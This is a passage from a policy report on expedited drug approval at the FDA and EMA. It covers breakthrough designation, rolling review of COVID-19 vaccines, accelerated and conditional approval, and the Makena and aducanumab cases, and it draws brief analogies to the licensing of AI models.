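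A harder problem is that designation often comes after pivotal trials, the ones on which approval mainly rests, have begun. *Assessing the Impact of US Food and Drug Administration Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (Pregelj et al., 2021) found that 96 of the 116 pivotal trials for breakthrough drugs approved between 2013 and 2018 were already under way or finished when the FDA granted the designation. The FDA says companies should ideally apply before these trials begin, so in most cases the designation came after the period when advice on trial design is most useful. *Breakthrough Therapy Designations*, an analysis by the trade publication Pink Sheet, similarly found that nearly a third of designations rested on data from pivotal-stage trials, later than the programme's architects had intended.

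The 20 trials that started after the designation were over eight months shorter than trials of drugs without it. These 20 did not differ in size or design from the 96 that started before the designation, so Pregelj and colleagues suggest that quicker answers from the FDA may have shortened them. They acknowledge, however, that drugs promising enough to earn an early designation may need shorter trials.

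The designation probably saves time, by the best estimates several months to a year. It is less certain how much of that saving comes from the advice. But Chandra and colleagues found a larger effect when phase 3 began after the designation, as one would expect if advice helps.

Darrow and colleagues found in 2020 that clinical development times had not fallen as expedited programmes multiplied, The Hospitalist reported, though they could not tell whether the times would otherwise have risen. Breakthrough status also went to only 12 per cent of new drugs in 2013 and 35 per cent in 2022.

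### What doctors know when the drug arrives

Saving a year would be less valuable if it meant that doctors knew less about the drug. Puthumana, Wallach and Ross reviewed the 46 breakthrough drugs that the FDA approved from 2012 to 2017. About half had no double-blind randomised trial, in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug, and more than half relied on a single pivotal trial, according to The Hospitalist's *For some approvals, the benefits are worth the risks*. In *Breakthrough Designation* (Brennan, 2018), Ross said that small, short trials leave doctors unsure whether the effect will last and whether it will appear in a larger group of patients. He nevertheless thought that the public, doctors and Congress wanted the FDA to accept this uncertainty in exchange for faster approval.

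According to the FDA, a trial's design depends on the disease rather than on whether the drug has breakthrough designation. If a late-stage cancer never shrinks without treatment, a trial with no control group can show that a drug works, and giving half the patients something else may be unethical.

Research is divided on whether breakthrough designation changes how trials are designed. Chandra and colleagues found that phase 3 trials of breakthrough drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to be randomised than expected and 45 points less likely to be double-blind, though no smaller. They attribute this to the programme. But Pregelj and colleagues showed that most such trials had started before the FDA granted the designation, so the agency could not have redesigned them in response to it. Unless the FDA was already giving similar advice before then, the diseases and the drugs more likely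 explain most of the difference.

Many breakthrough drugs also won approval on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what matters to the patient. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) covers 157 first approvals of breakthrough drugs up to the end of 2023. The FDA granted 52 of these through accelerated approval and required follow-up studies for all of them. The other 105 were ordinary approvals, but 61 of them rested on surrogates alone. The FDA required a study to confirm the benefit for only four of those 61.

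Some surrogates predict patient outcomes much better than others. Thirteen of those 61 approvals were for infectious diseases, where clearing the virus from the blood can be very good evidence that a patient will recover. For 39 of the 61, the FDA already listed the measurement as one it might accept for that disease. The figures show that doctors can still have much to learn about a drug after approval, even when the legal standard is unchanged. Mooghali and colleagues did not compare breakthrough drugs with others, so their study is not evidence that the designation lowered the standard.

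To assess safety, Chandra and colleagues counted reports of harm in the first two to six months on the market. Breakthrough drugs had more reports in total but no more per user, and the researchers could rule out a per-user increase of more than about 20 per cent. But Downing and colleagues found that safety problems often take years to emerge, so this result is weak evidence about rare or slow harms.

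It took longer to establish whether breakthrough drugs are better for patients. Hwang and colleagues compared 58 new cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2017. Those with the designation were no better than the others at shrinking tumours or delaying the disease, and their rates of death and side effects were no higher. Michaeli and colleagues later studied 355 approved cancer uses and found a modest advantage, with breakthrough drugs extending median survival by 4.8 months, compared with 3.2 for the others. In another study by Hwang and colleagues, breakthrough drugs were four times as likely to have high therapeutic value. The FDA therefore seems to be choosing better drugs on average, but many of them fall well short of a breakthrough.

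### Can the FDA judge a programme it helped to design?

David Shaywitz, writing about Keytruda, said the designation "fundamentally changes the relationship between the FDA and the company developing the drug". He meant it as praise, but the change could also worry patients, because officials who have spent years advising a company may come to want the drug to succeed. If the trial gives a doubtful result, they may find it awkward to criticise a design they recommended. Involving senior managers could make this worse, for much the same reason that CSPI objected to their role in the National Priority Vouchers.

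Defenders can reply that the FDA gives advice on trial design before anyone knows the results. If the FDA and the company agree in advance on what the trial must show, the company will find it harder to change the measure of success afterwards, and the FDA will have a clear basis for saying no. The agency still reviews the full data, and it can withdraw the designation. Refusing to talk to companies would also be bad for patients, who would volunteer for trials that could never answer the FDA's questions.

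This reply is strongest when the agreement is specific and in writing, and weaker for a single-group trial with a surrogate endpoint, where officials have more room to interpret the results generously. The evidence on side effects is also inconclusive, because an agency that had grown too close to a company might overestimate a drug's benefits without missing any of its harms. A better test would be to have reviewers who had never advised the company judge the same file, and measure how often they disagreed with the FDA.

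Outside advisers provide some of that distance, but the FDA does not have to follow their advice. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which its advisory committee had not recommended. An agency that advised AI developers during model training would need a similar separation between the people who advise developers and those who make the licensing decision.

### A misleading name

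The other objection is that the word "breakthrough" suggests a drug has been proven much better, when the FDA grants the status on early evidence that it *may* be. In one experiment that Michaeli and colleagues describe, 11 per cent of consumers who read a plain description of a drug thought it was very or completely effective, compared with 25 per cent of those whose description included the word "breakthrough". The share who thought the evidence was strong rose from 43 to 63 per cent.

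In another study, researchers offered doctors two drugs with the same effectiveness, safety, evidence and cost, and 94 per cent chose the one with the breakthrough designation.

These doctors had been told that the two drugs were equal, so the name should not have swayed them. It might reasonably guide a doctor who knew nothing else about the drugs, since breakthrough drugs do seem somewhat better on average. Congress could easily fix the problem by giving the programme a duller name, such as "intensive development support", and companies would still get the same meetings and advice.

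## Rolling submission and the European rolling review of COVID-19 vaccines

A company with a fast track or breakthrough drug can send the FDA finished parts of its marketing application before the rest is ready. This rolling submission lets the agency start reading early but does not require it to.

The EMA went further during the COVID-19 pandemic. In its rolling review, assessors examined each batch of vaccine data as it arrived, while the trials were still running, and sent the company questions about it. Early submission is easy to confuse with early assessment, partly because the FDA's guidance also calls its own, looser arrangement "rolling review".

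### Early submission at the FDA

The company and the FDA first agree on which data will support the drug's effectiveness, how to divide the application and when each part will arrive. They usually do this at the meeting shortly before the application, but for a breakthrough drug they can do it as early as the end of phase 2.

According to the FDA guidance, the agency generally accepts only complete sections, such as all the manufacturing data or all the animal studies, and does not take drafts. It occasionally accepts an incomplete section if reviewers could do useful work on it. For example, it might accept manufacturing data without the long-term results on how well the drug keeps.

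The company has to pay the application fee before the FDA may review any section. Even then, the FDA does not promise to start early. Its decision depends on how busy the reviewers are, what other work is urgent, how soon the remaining sections will arrive and whether an early start would be efficient. A section submitted three months early may therefore go unreviewed until the rest of the application arrives.

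By law, the review clock starts only when the company tells the FDA that the application is complete. Merck sent the first part of its Keytruda application in January 2014 and the last part at the end of February. The FDA counted from the end of February, so the official review time excludes any reading that reviewers did before then.

This rule protects the agency from unfinished applications like those that slowed its reviews in the 1980s. If the review clock started with the first section, companies could start it early by sending the easy parts first.

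Rolling submission saves time only if reviewers are available to read the data as it arrives. An AI developer would likewise save no time by sending early test results to an agency with nobody available to read them.

### Real-Time Oncology Review

In February 2018 the FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence, which oversees the review of cancer drugs, began a pilot programme called Real-Time Oncology Review to look at the most important trial results first. A company can send key parts of a section of its application before finishing the whole section. Gao, Roberts and Guy (2022) describe the process in *Maximizing Regulatory Review Efficiency*. All three worked for the drug company Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, which had put six applications through the programme by July 2021.

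The FDA set three criteria: the drug should be likely to improve substantially on available treatment, the trial should have a straightforward design, and its endpoints should be easy to interpret. At first the agency mostly accepted new uses of drugs it had already approved. From December 2018 it also accepted drugs with new active ingredients.

The work starts when a trial ends and the company learns which patients received the drug. The company sends the FDA its datasets, analysis programs and a draft label, and FDA staff run their own analyses. The company also fills in a template modelled on the FDA's review document, and reviewers check the company's claims against the full trial reports. If the data are badly organised or the FDA disagrees with an analysis, the company finds out before the official review period starts. In return, the company has to answer questions at short notice,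 and the first 12 weeks after the results arrive are especially demanding.

By May 2021 the FDA had approved ten drugs with new active ingredients through the programme. Approval took between 4 and 16 months from submission of the final part of the application, with an average of 7.15 months. The usual goal for such drugs under priority review is eight months, including the filing check. The cancer drug Jemperli took 16 months because pandemic travel restrictions kept inspectors from visiting its factory, a delay that seeing the trial data early could not prevent. Without Jemperli, the average was about six months.

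The other quick approvals are hard to attribute to the programme, because all ten drugs also had priority review and eight had breakthrough designation. Gao and colleagues found that, among cancer drugs with breakthrough status approved in 2020, the five in the programme took 6.0 months on average and the five outside it took 5.85. The medians were 5 and 5.5 months respectively, slightly favouring the programme. The sample is too small for either difference to mean much.

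*Premarket Evidence and Postmarketing Requirements for Real-Time Oncology Review Indication Approvals* reports shorter median approval times for drugs in the programme. But the same difficulty arises for new uses of existing drugs, because all 12 that went through the programme between 2017 and 2019 also had priority review, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals*.

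These times also start from the final part of the application, so they leave out any earlier work by reviewers. If drugs inside and outside the programme take equally long after that point, reviewers in the programme have had the data for longer. The programme may have given them more time to think without getting the drug to patients any sooner. That extra time would still be useful, given the evidence that decisions made close to a deadline turn out worse.

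### How the EMA reviewed vaccines in cycles

The EMA reserves rolling review for public health emergencies and had used it for vaccines in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In the COVID-19 pandemic, it first used the procedure for the antiviral drug remdesivir. The first COVID-19 vaccine to enter rolling review was AstraZeneca's, developed with the University of Oxford.

The EMA's committee on human medicines decided whether to begin a rolling review, with help from a pandemic task force of experts from the EMA and national agencies. The task force talked to developers early, looked for promising products and judged whether there was enough evidence to start. The EMA began reviewing AstraZeneca's vaccine based on laboratory studies and small early trials suggesting that it triggered the production of antibodies and T cells, which help fight the virus. This was far less evidence than the EMA would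 need for approval. When the review began, the EMA announced that it had reached no conclusion about the vaccine's safety or effectiveness and would apply its usual standards.

The company then sent its first batch of data, which usually came from laboratory studies, as AstraZeneca's did. Manufacturing data and trial results tended to come later. The EMA's *Fast-track procedures for treatments and vaccines for COVID-19* puts each review cycle at about two weeks, depending on the amount of data. The EMA and the company agreed the timing of each cycle in advance. Assessors sent questions about the data, and the company had to answer them before the next cycle could begin.

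Once the committee judged there was enough evidence, it invited the company to apply formally. Assessors had already read most of the file, so they could concentrate on the newest data and any unanswered questions. The committee also held extraordinary meetings so that finished assessments did not have to wait for the next scheduled meeting.

The vaccines received conditional marketing authorisation, which accepts less complete evidence and requires the company to supply the rest later. This concession was separate from the early start of the review, because an agency can begin reviewing data early and still require all the usual evidence before it decides.

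*COVID-19 made the impossible possible* (Marinus, Mofid and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the review cycles for the first four approved vaccines from the EMA's published assessments. It found that each vaccine went through one to three cycles of 16 to 45 days, all longer than the planned two weeks. The researchers worked for Sanofi, a vaccine maker, and favour wider use of rolling review.

| | FDA rolling submission | Real-Time Oncology Review | EMA rolling review |
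|---|---|---|---|
| What arrives early | Complete sections | Main trial data and a draft label | Batches of data, often beginning with laboratory studies |
| Does the regulator start early? | Only if it chooses to | Yes, once the main datasets arrive | Yes, in agreed cycles |
| When the usual count begins | When the application is complete | When the final part arrives | When the company formally applies |

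### What the 21-day figure leaves out

The EMA began its rolling review of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 6 October 2020. Phase 3 trials were still under way in the United States, Brazil, South Africa and Argentina, according to FDAnews' *EU Evaluating Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Using Rolling Review* (2020). The companies formally applied on 1 December, and the European Commission authorised the vaccine on 21 December.

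The vaccine was authorised 76 days after its rolling review began. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the time from application to authorisation as 21 days, compared with a standard 210. That tenfold difference overstates how much faster the review was, because assessors had already been working on the vaccine for eight weeks when the companies applied.

The standard figure leaves out even more, because the 210 active days exclude both the company's time for answering questions and the wait for the Commission's decision. Counting everything gives:

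*standard route = 210 active days + about 120 days for the company's answers + 67 days for the Commission = about 400 days*

The Pfizer-BioNTech review was therefore about five times as fast as the standard route, rather than ten times. But it saved roughly 320 days, more than the 189 in the usual comparison.

The days after application are also a poor guide to how the vaccines compared with each other.

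| Vaccine | Rolling review began | Authorised | Days after application | Days in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 1 October 2020 | 29 January 2021 | 17 | 120 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 6 October 2020 | 21 December 2020 | 21 | 76 |
| Janssen | 1 December 2020 | 11 March 2021 | 23 | 100 |
| Moderna | 16 November 2020 | 6 January 2021 | 36 | 51 |

Moderna had the shortest review overall, but its final stage was the longest because it applied about two weeks after its rolling review began, when assessors still had much of the work to do. AstraZeneca had the longest review and the shortest final stage. Waiting longer to apply makes the final stage look faster without making the vaccine available any sooner.

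The table also shows roughly how much time the early start saved. If the EMA had waited for Pfizer and BioNTech to apply on 1 December, and had then done the earlier eight weeks of work at the same pace, authorisation would have come in the middle of February. Eight weeks is the most the early start could have saved, because assessors probably spent part of that time waiting for data. If the whole review had instead taken 51 days, as Moderna's did, authorisation would have come on 21 January, a month later than it did.

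So the early start probably saved one to two months, which mattered a great deal in the middle of a pandemic winter. Moderna is an imperfect comparison, because its vaccine used the same mRNA technology as Pfizer's and assessors may have learned from reviewing that one.

The rest of the 320 days saved came from faster work. National agencies moved staff onto the vaccines, companies answered questions quickly, and the committee met when it needed to. Marinus and colleagues report that the Commission issued its decisions within a day of the EMA's recommendation. A regulator could do all of this for an application submitted all at once.

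### What made the vaccines themselves fast

Faster review was only a small part of why the vaccines reached the public so quickly. Marinus and colleagues cite an average of almost ten years from the first human trial to approval for new drugs developed since 2000. The COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year. Faster review explains less than one year of the roughly nine-year difference, and the early start explains a month or two. The ten-year average covers drugs of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide to how long these vaccines would otherwise have taken.

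Much of the time saved came from the trials. Developers normally finish one phase before starting the next, but one company began phase 2 based on early results from phase 1. Others wrote a single plan covering several phases, much as Merck had kept expanding its first Keytruda trial. Developers also built on more than a decade of research on mRNA vaccines.

*Overview of approved COVID-19 vaccines in the EU*, a report from two Swedish public agencies, explains that high infection rates also helped speed up the trials. A trial can show whether a vaccine works only after enough participants have caught the disease to compare the vaccinated group with the others. If a trial needs 150 infections, it will reach that number about four times as fast when the virus is spreading four times as fast. Regulators can't control how fast a disease spreads, and a trial of a vaccine for a rare disease might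 take years to reach the same number.

Companies also spent money before they knew whether their vaccines worked. According to EMA's *COVID-19 vaccines*, they assigned more people to the work at once, expanded their factories and in some cases started making doses before authorisation. If a vaccine had failed, those doses would have been worthless. Support from the European Commission and other governments made this financial risk more reasonable. Early manufacturing meant that doses were ready when approval came, though it did not make approval itself faster.

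Regulators gave faster advice during development as well. *COVID-19 Lessons learned*, a review by the EMA and the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies, reports that formal scientific advice took at most 20 days instead of the usual 40 to 70. Agreeing a plan for studies in children took 20 days instead of 120.

Shortening the trials made the speed of the review much more important. When trials take nine years, a 400-day review adds only about an eighth to that time. For the COVID-19 vaccines, a review of that length would have taken longer than all the human trials.

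### The cost in staff

Between 2020 and 2023 the EMA handled 58 rolling review data packages and 13 initial applications for COVID-19 medicines. That is about four and a half packages per application, though some packages never led to one. Each package needed assessors, most of whom work for national agencies and already had other medicines to review. The EMA was also still settling into the Netherlands after leaving London because of Brexit.

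HMA-EMA acknowledge that the workload rose considerably and experts became hard to find. Other work suffered, including advice on medicines for other diseases. Some companies made matters worse by entering rolling review too soon. Assessors started on their data and then had to stop because the companies could not supply the key evidence for a formal application.

Claessens, Beirne and colleagues interviewed 18 people from industry and public bodies in 2022 for *Future-Proofing European Pharmaceutical Regulatory and Market Access Practices* (2025). Regulators told them that rolling review increased the total time staff spent on an application, even though the decision came sooner. This makes sense because assessors who read a file in pieces have to remind themselves of earlier material and check whether new results change their conclusions. Only three of the 18 worked for medicines regulators,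 but their account agrees with HMA-EMA's findings.

One person in industry said that a company might submit data too early on a product that turned out not to work, and added that "assessors time is very precious". Several participants from public bodies complained that companies had often sent immature data.

The fee did little to discourage this. The EMA charged €148,400 for a rolling review, half the basic fee for a full application, according to Pink Sheet's *Pandemic Expected To Drive Rolling Review Upsurge At EMA*. It then deducted this from the formal application fee, as RAPS reported, and small and medium-sized companies got a 90 per cent reduction. A company that eventually applied therefore paid no more than for an ordinary review, however many cycles its product needed. The EMA still received a fee for reviews that never led to an application.

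The HMA and EMA want to keep rolling review for future emergencies but to choose products more carefully and turn away premature submissions. Marinus and colleagues also say that companies should send mature, checked data in each cycle. But waiting for mature data gives up part of the head start. The best time to begin review is probably when a batch of data is final, even if the application is not. The FDA's rule against drafts serves the same purpose.

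### Reviews that did not end in approval

Like breakthrough designation, rolling review raises the worry that officials who work closely with a company may find it harder to refuse approval. In a rolling review, officials see the trial's results as well as advising on the trial, and the public knows that a review is under way. One industry participant told Claessens and colleagues that continuous involvement could blur the line between evaluating a product and helping to develop it. Another approvingly described regulators as "largely sitting alongside us" while the company analysed its trial data.

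The EMA began a rolling review of a vaccine from the German company CureVac in February 2021. That summer, CureVac's large trial found the vaccine only 48 per cent effective, well below the vaccines already in use. The company withdrew it from review in October, shortly after the sixth review cycle began. None of the first four approved vaccines had needed more than three cycles.

The EMA began its review of Sputnik V, developed by Russia's Gamaleya institute, in March 2021. Hungary was already using the vaccine under national emergency rules, which put some political pressure on the agency, but the EU has never authorised it. HMA-EMA do not name the products whose reviews stalled for lack of key data, though Sputnik V appears to fit the description.

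Starting a review early does not guarantee approval. The EMA spent months reviewing the two vaccines but approved neither, even though Europe badly wanted more doses. The American company Eli Lilly also withdrew a pair of antibody treatments during rolling review.

These cases are a fairly easy test, however, because the EMA never had to refuse a vaccine. CureVac withdrew after a disappointing trial, and the Sputnik V review never reached a formal application. It would have been harder to reject a vaccine with complete but borderline evidence after months of close work with its developer. Approval rates don't show whether the EMA would do so either. It invites a formal application only once it thinks the evidence is sufficient, so most formal applications should succeed.

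A stalled review lets the company keep saying that its product is under review and lets the regulator avoid an unpopular decision. A fixed date for supplying missing evidence, after which the review closes, would prevent this and free the assessors for other work.

### Phased review after the pandemic

Claessens and colleagues interviewed people in industry and public officials. Both groups wanted rolling review in future emergencies but disagreed about using it in ordinary times. Most of the officials thought it needed too many staff and preferred the EMA's existing tools, such as accelerated assessment, which has a limit of 150 active days, and PRIME, which gives early support to developers of promising medicines. Some in industry wanted rolling review for selected drugs.

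The EU has since decided to allow a version of rolling review outside emergencies. Its governments and Parliament reached a political agreement on a broad reform of medicines law in December 2025, and Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The reform introduces phased review for medicines of major public health interest. *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, DG SANTE, also lists a cut in the standard assessment from 210 days to 180. Most of the new rules will apply from late 2028.

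For medicines that national agencies authorise without the EMA, the reform will also let those agencies stop within 90 days if the file is not good or mature enough for them to complete the assessment.

The EMA is already trying phased review. In July 2026 it started one for daraxonrasib, the pancreatic cancer drug that also went through the FDA's National Priority Voucher programme. The committee will assess manufacturing, laboratory and clinical data as they mature. According to PharmTech (2026), patients whose pancreatic cancer has spread and worsened after their first treatment typically live about six months and have few other options.

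The EMA says that the usual standards apply and that it expects the review to be shorter than normal, but has not predicted how long it will take. It will choose further medicines case by case. They must be likely to meet an unmet medical need and be of major public health interest, and an early start must be feasible and likely to save time. If the EMA applies that last condition strictly, it could avoid many premature reviews like those that wasted assessors' time during the pandemic.

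## Accelerated and conditional approval: release on less evidence

Accelerated approval in the US and conditional marketing authorisation in the EU let a company sell a drug before all the usual evidence exists, provided that it supplies the missing evidence later. Unlike priority review, breakthrough designation and rolling review, both lower the evidence requirement. This saves time when the evidence takes years to collect, because a regulator cannot read early what does not exist yet. To show that a cancer drug prolongs life, for example, researchers may have to follow patients for years and compare how many die.

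### Accelerated approval in the United States

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992. The drug must treat a serious condition and generally offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatment, but the company can show an effect on a surrogate endpoint instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better. The law, quoted in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), requires that the surrogate endpoint be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA also accepts an intermediate clinical endpoint, an early result (such as fewer premature births) that probably predicts a more important one (such as fewer infant deaths).

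Many trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so a drug can get ordinary approval by lowering blood pressure, a surrogate measure, without counting strokes. Accelerated approval is for drugs tested on surrogates whose link to patient benefit is less well established. Tumour shrinkage is a common example. It can be misleading because the tumour may soon grow back or side effects may cancel out the benefit.

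Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, recommend pooling the results of many trials to test whether a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, predicts a treatment's effect on survival. It does if treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on survival. Showing that patients whose tumours shrink live longer isn't enough, since they may have been healthier to begin with. The paper reports only a weak to moderate link between the two effects for the usual cancer surrogates.

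After approval, the company must complete a confirmatory trial, which tests whether the expected benefit is real. If it is, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval. The trials before approval tend to be smaller or shorter than usual, so doctors know less about both the benefit and any rare or delayed side effects.

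Under the FDA's general guidance, a drug whose benefit is still unconfirmed does not count as an existing treatment when the agency considers the next application. A second drug for the same disease can therefore get accelerated approval too. The agency prefers this because the first drug may turn out not to work.

### Conditional marketing authorisation in the European Union

The EU has had its own version since 2006. It covers medicines for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, medicines for rare diseases, and medicines for emergencies such as a pandemic, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. The EMA must be satisfied on four points:

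- the benefits outweigh the risks on the evidence so far
- the company will probably be able to supply the full data
- the medicine meets an unmet medical need
- the benefit of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of the missing data

A conditional marketing authorisation comes with specific obligations, which are studies or data the company must deliver by published dates. It lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it at least six months before it expires, according to PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*. The EU had granted 89 of these authorisations by the end of 2023, 42 of them in the previous four years.

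| | US accelerated approval | EU conditional authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| What may be missing | Direct proof that patients benefit | Part of the clinical data; in an emergency, also laboratory and manufacturing data |
| What the company owes | A confirmatory trial | The specific obligations |
| How long it lasts | No fixed term | One year, renewable |
| What happens if nobody acts | The drug stays on sale | The authorisation expires |

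The last row matters most when a confirmatory trial's results are disappointing. In the United States, it is up to the FDA to withdraw the drug's approval, which the company may resist, while in Europe the company has to apply for another year of approval.

### What was missing for the COVID-19 vaccines

The EU authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020 with six specific obligations, listed in EMA's *Assessment report on the renewal of the marketing authorisation assessment report* (2022). Five concerned manufacturing. For example, the vaccine contained some shortened pieces of mRNA, and the company had to check whether these could produce proteins similar enough to human ones to provoke an autoimmune reaction. It also had to show that full-scale batches from the factory in Puurs, Belgium, were consistent, and to explain how its suppliers made two of the ingredients.

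The data for these five obligations were due by July 2021. The company delivered the last of them on 2 August, and the EMA had closed all five by February 2022.

The sixth obligation was the final report of the main trial, due in December 2023. The EMA later added a report on a trial in children. In 2022 the company asked to drop both. Many people in the main trial's control group had by then received the vaccine, so the trial no longer offered a proper comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The EMA agreed that this had been unavoidable and that further follow-up would no longer be informative. It also did not expect the children's trial to change its conclusions.

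In September 2022 the agency recommended standard authorisations for the vaccine and for Moderna's. According to the EMA, it relied on existing trial results, observational studies and experience from the vaccines' very wide use. The manufacturing gaps were filled as planned, but the clinical gap was filled with different evidence from what had been planned. If the confirmatory trial of a drug for a rare cancer lost its control group, there would not be nearly as much other data to rely on.

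The United States first released its COVID-19 vaccines under emergency use authorisation, which is not an approval. During a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product if it may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

### How often the proof arrives

Cancer drugs received more than 80 per cent of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020, so most of the research is about them. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs to which the FDA gave accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Manufacturers had more than five years to produce the missing evidence for each use.

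Of the 46 uses, 29 had moved to regular approval and 10 had lost their approval. The other seven were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43 per cent), so at least nine of the 29 moved to regular approval without that evidence.

The researchers also examined the evidence behind all 48 conversions of drugs approved from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 19 on longer survival, 21 on a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and seven on tumour shrinkage, which had often been the basis for the accelerated approval too. It converted one drug despite a negative trial.

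In slow-growing cancers, survival may not be the best measure because later treatments can obscure the effect of the first. Cliff recommends good data on quality of life in these cases, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). But he also warns that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because it becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

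The time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study's five years of approvals. Part of this apparent improvement comes from the study's method, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by 2024.

*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022), written entirely by employees of the drug company Amgen, is more favourable about the record. It calls the programme largely successful because half of all accelerated approvals had become regular ones, in a median of 3.2 years. Naci and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of the approvals granted up to 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Both can be true, and some of the unfinished trials were for recent approvals. But the 3.2-year median covers only the drugs that had converted, not those still waiting.

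A long wait for full approval may be a sign that a drug does not extend survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials, of which 34 showed a survival benefit. Drugs with that benefit reached full approval in a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the rest. Large effects show up sooner, and companies presumably move faster when they expect good results.

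Conditional approvals in Europe have been slower to reach a final outcome, though the drugs are also more recent. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) studied 26 cancer medicines in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*. By March 2025, ten had moved to a standard authorisation, two had been withdrawn, and 14 were still conditional. They put the median time to a final outcome at almost four and a half years.

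The original evidence was thin. Of the 28 main studies behind these medicines, 26 had no comparison group, and all 28 used surrogates as their main measure. The median study had about 100 patients. One of the medicines, rucaparib, was authorised after tumours shrank in 55 per cent of patients with a form of ovarian cancer. A later trial found no survival advantage over chemotherapy.

### Makena: a result that did not repeat

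Makena was an injected synthetic hormone for pregnant women who had already had a premature birth. In its first large trial, 36.3 per cent of the women who were given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 per cent of those on placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. The FDA granted Makena accelerated approval in 2011 because fewer premature births should mean healthier babies.

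The larger, international confirmatory trial reported in 2019. It found no reduction in births before 35 weeks or in illness among newborns, according to *Progesterone Exposure in Pregnancy, Obstetric Stabilization, and Developmental Outcomes*. Makena had not repeated its earlier effect on premature birth, the surrogate. The FDA had relied on one trial whose result did not hold up, or perhaps held only for the kind of women who took part in it. Makena is often described as a surrogate that failed, but the weak point was that trial's result rather than the link between premature birth and a baby's health.

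FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer, Covis, fought it. The hearing did not take place until October 2022, when outside experts voted 14 to 1 to take the drug off the market, Michigan Public (2023) reported. The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval with immediate effect on 6 April 2023, four years after the disappointing trial and twelve years after the drug was approved.

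This was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug it had approved on early data off the market, according to Fortune (2023). Other companies had withdrawn their drugs once the agency made its intentions clear. During the dispute, women kept taking a drug that can cause blood clots and depression and had no confirmed benefit.

Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023) reported that Christopher Zahn, of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, objected to the decision because it removed the only approved treatment for these patients. That is a loss only if the drug works for some of them. But his objection shows how hard it becomes to withdraw a drug once doctors have prescribed it for years and have nothing else to offer.

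### Aducanumab: a disputed surrogate

Aducanumab removes amyloid plaques, deposits of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with more than 1,600 patients in each. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would fail.

Six months later the company announced that the prediction had been wrong. Patients on the high dose in EMERGE had worsened by 1.35 points on a scale from 0 to 18, compared with 1.74 on placebo, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*. That is 22 per cent less decline, but a difference of only 0.39 points. ENGAGE did not show the same benefit.

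The FDA's outside advisers concluded that the trials had not proved that aducanumab slowed Alzheimer's disease. On 7 June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval on a different basis, that the drug reduced amyloid plaque. It had not asked the advisers whether plaque was an acceptable surrogate.

But Biogen had already measured the outcome that plaque was supposed to predict in two large trials, and got conflicting results. The drug had cleared plaque in both, which was a reason to doubt that clearing plaque was enough. It also had a serious side effect, swelling in the brain, which affected up to 41 per cent of patients at the highest dose in an earlier study, according to *Novel Therapeutic Strategies in Alzheimer’s Disease*. Most of those affected had no symptoms.

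The FDA required a confirmatory trial to settle the matter, but the trial never produced an answer. In April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in randomised trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024, citing its priorities and denying any concern about safety or effectiveness, as *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports.

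Clearing plaque may still be some indication that a drug helps patients. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears it, modestly slowed decline in its confirmatory trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. But the FDA did not have that trial's results in 2021, and one success does not show that every drug that clears plaque helps patients.

### The 2022 reform

Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and a company already earning money from the drug has little reason to hurry. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) points out that the FDA has long been able to withdraw a drug if the company does not conduct its confirmatory trial with "due diligence". However, the FDA can use this power only after the company has failed to do so.

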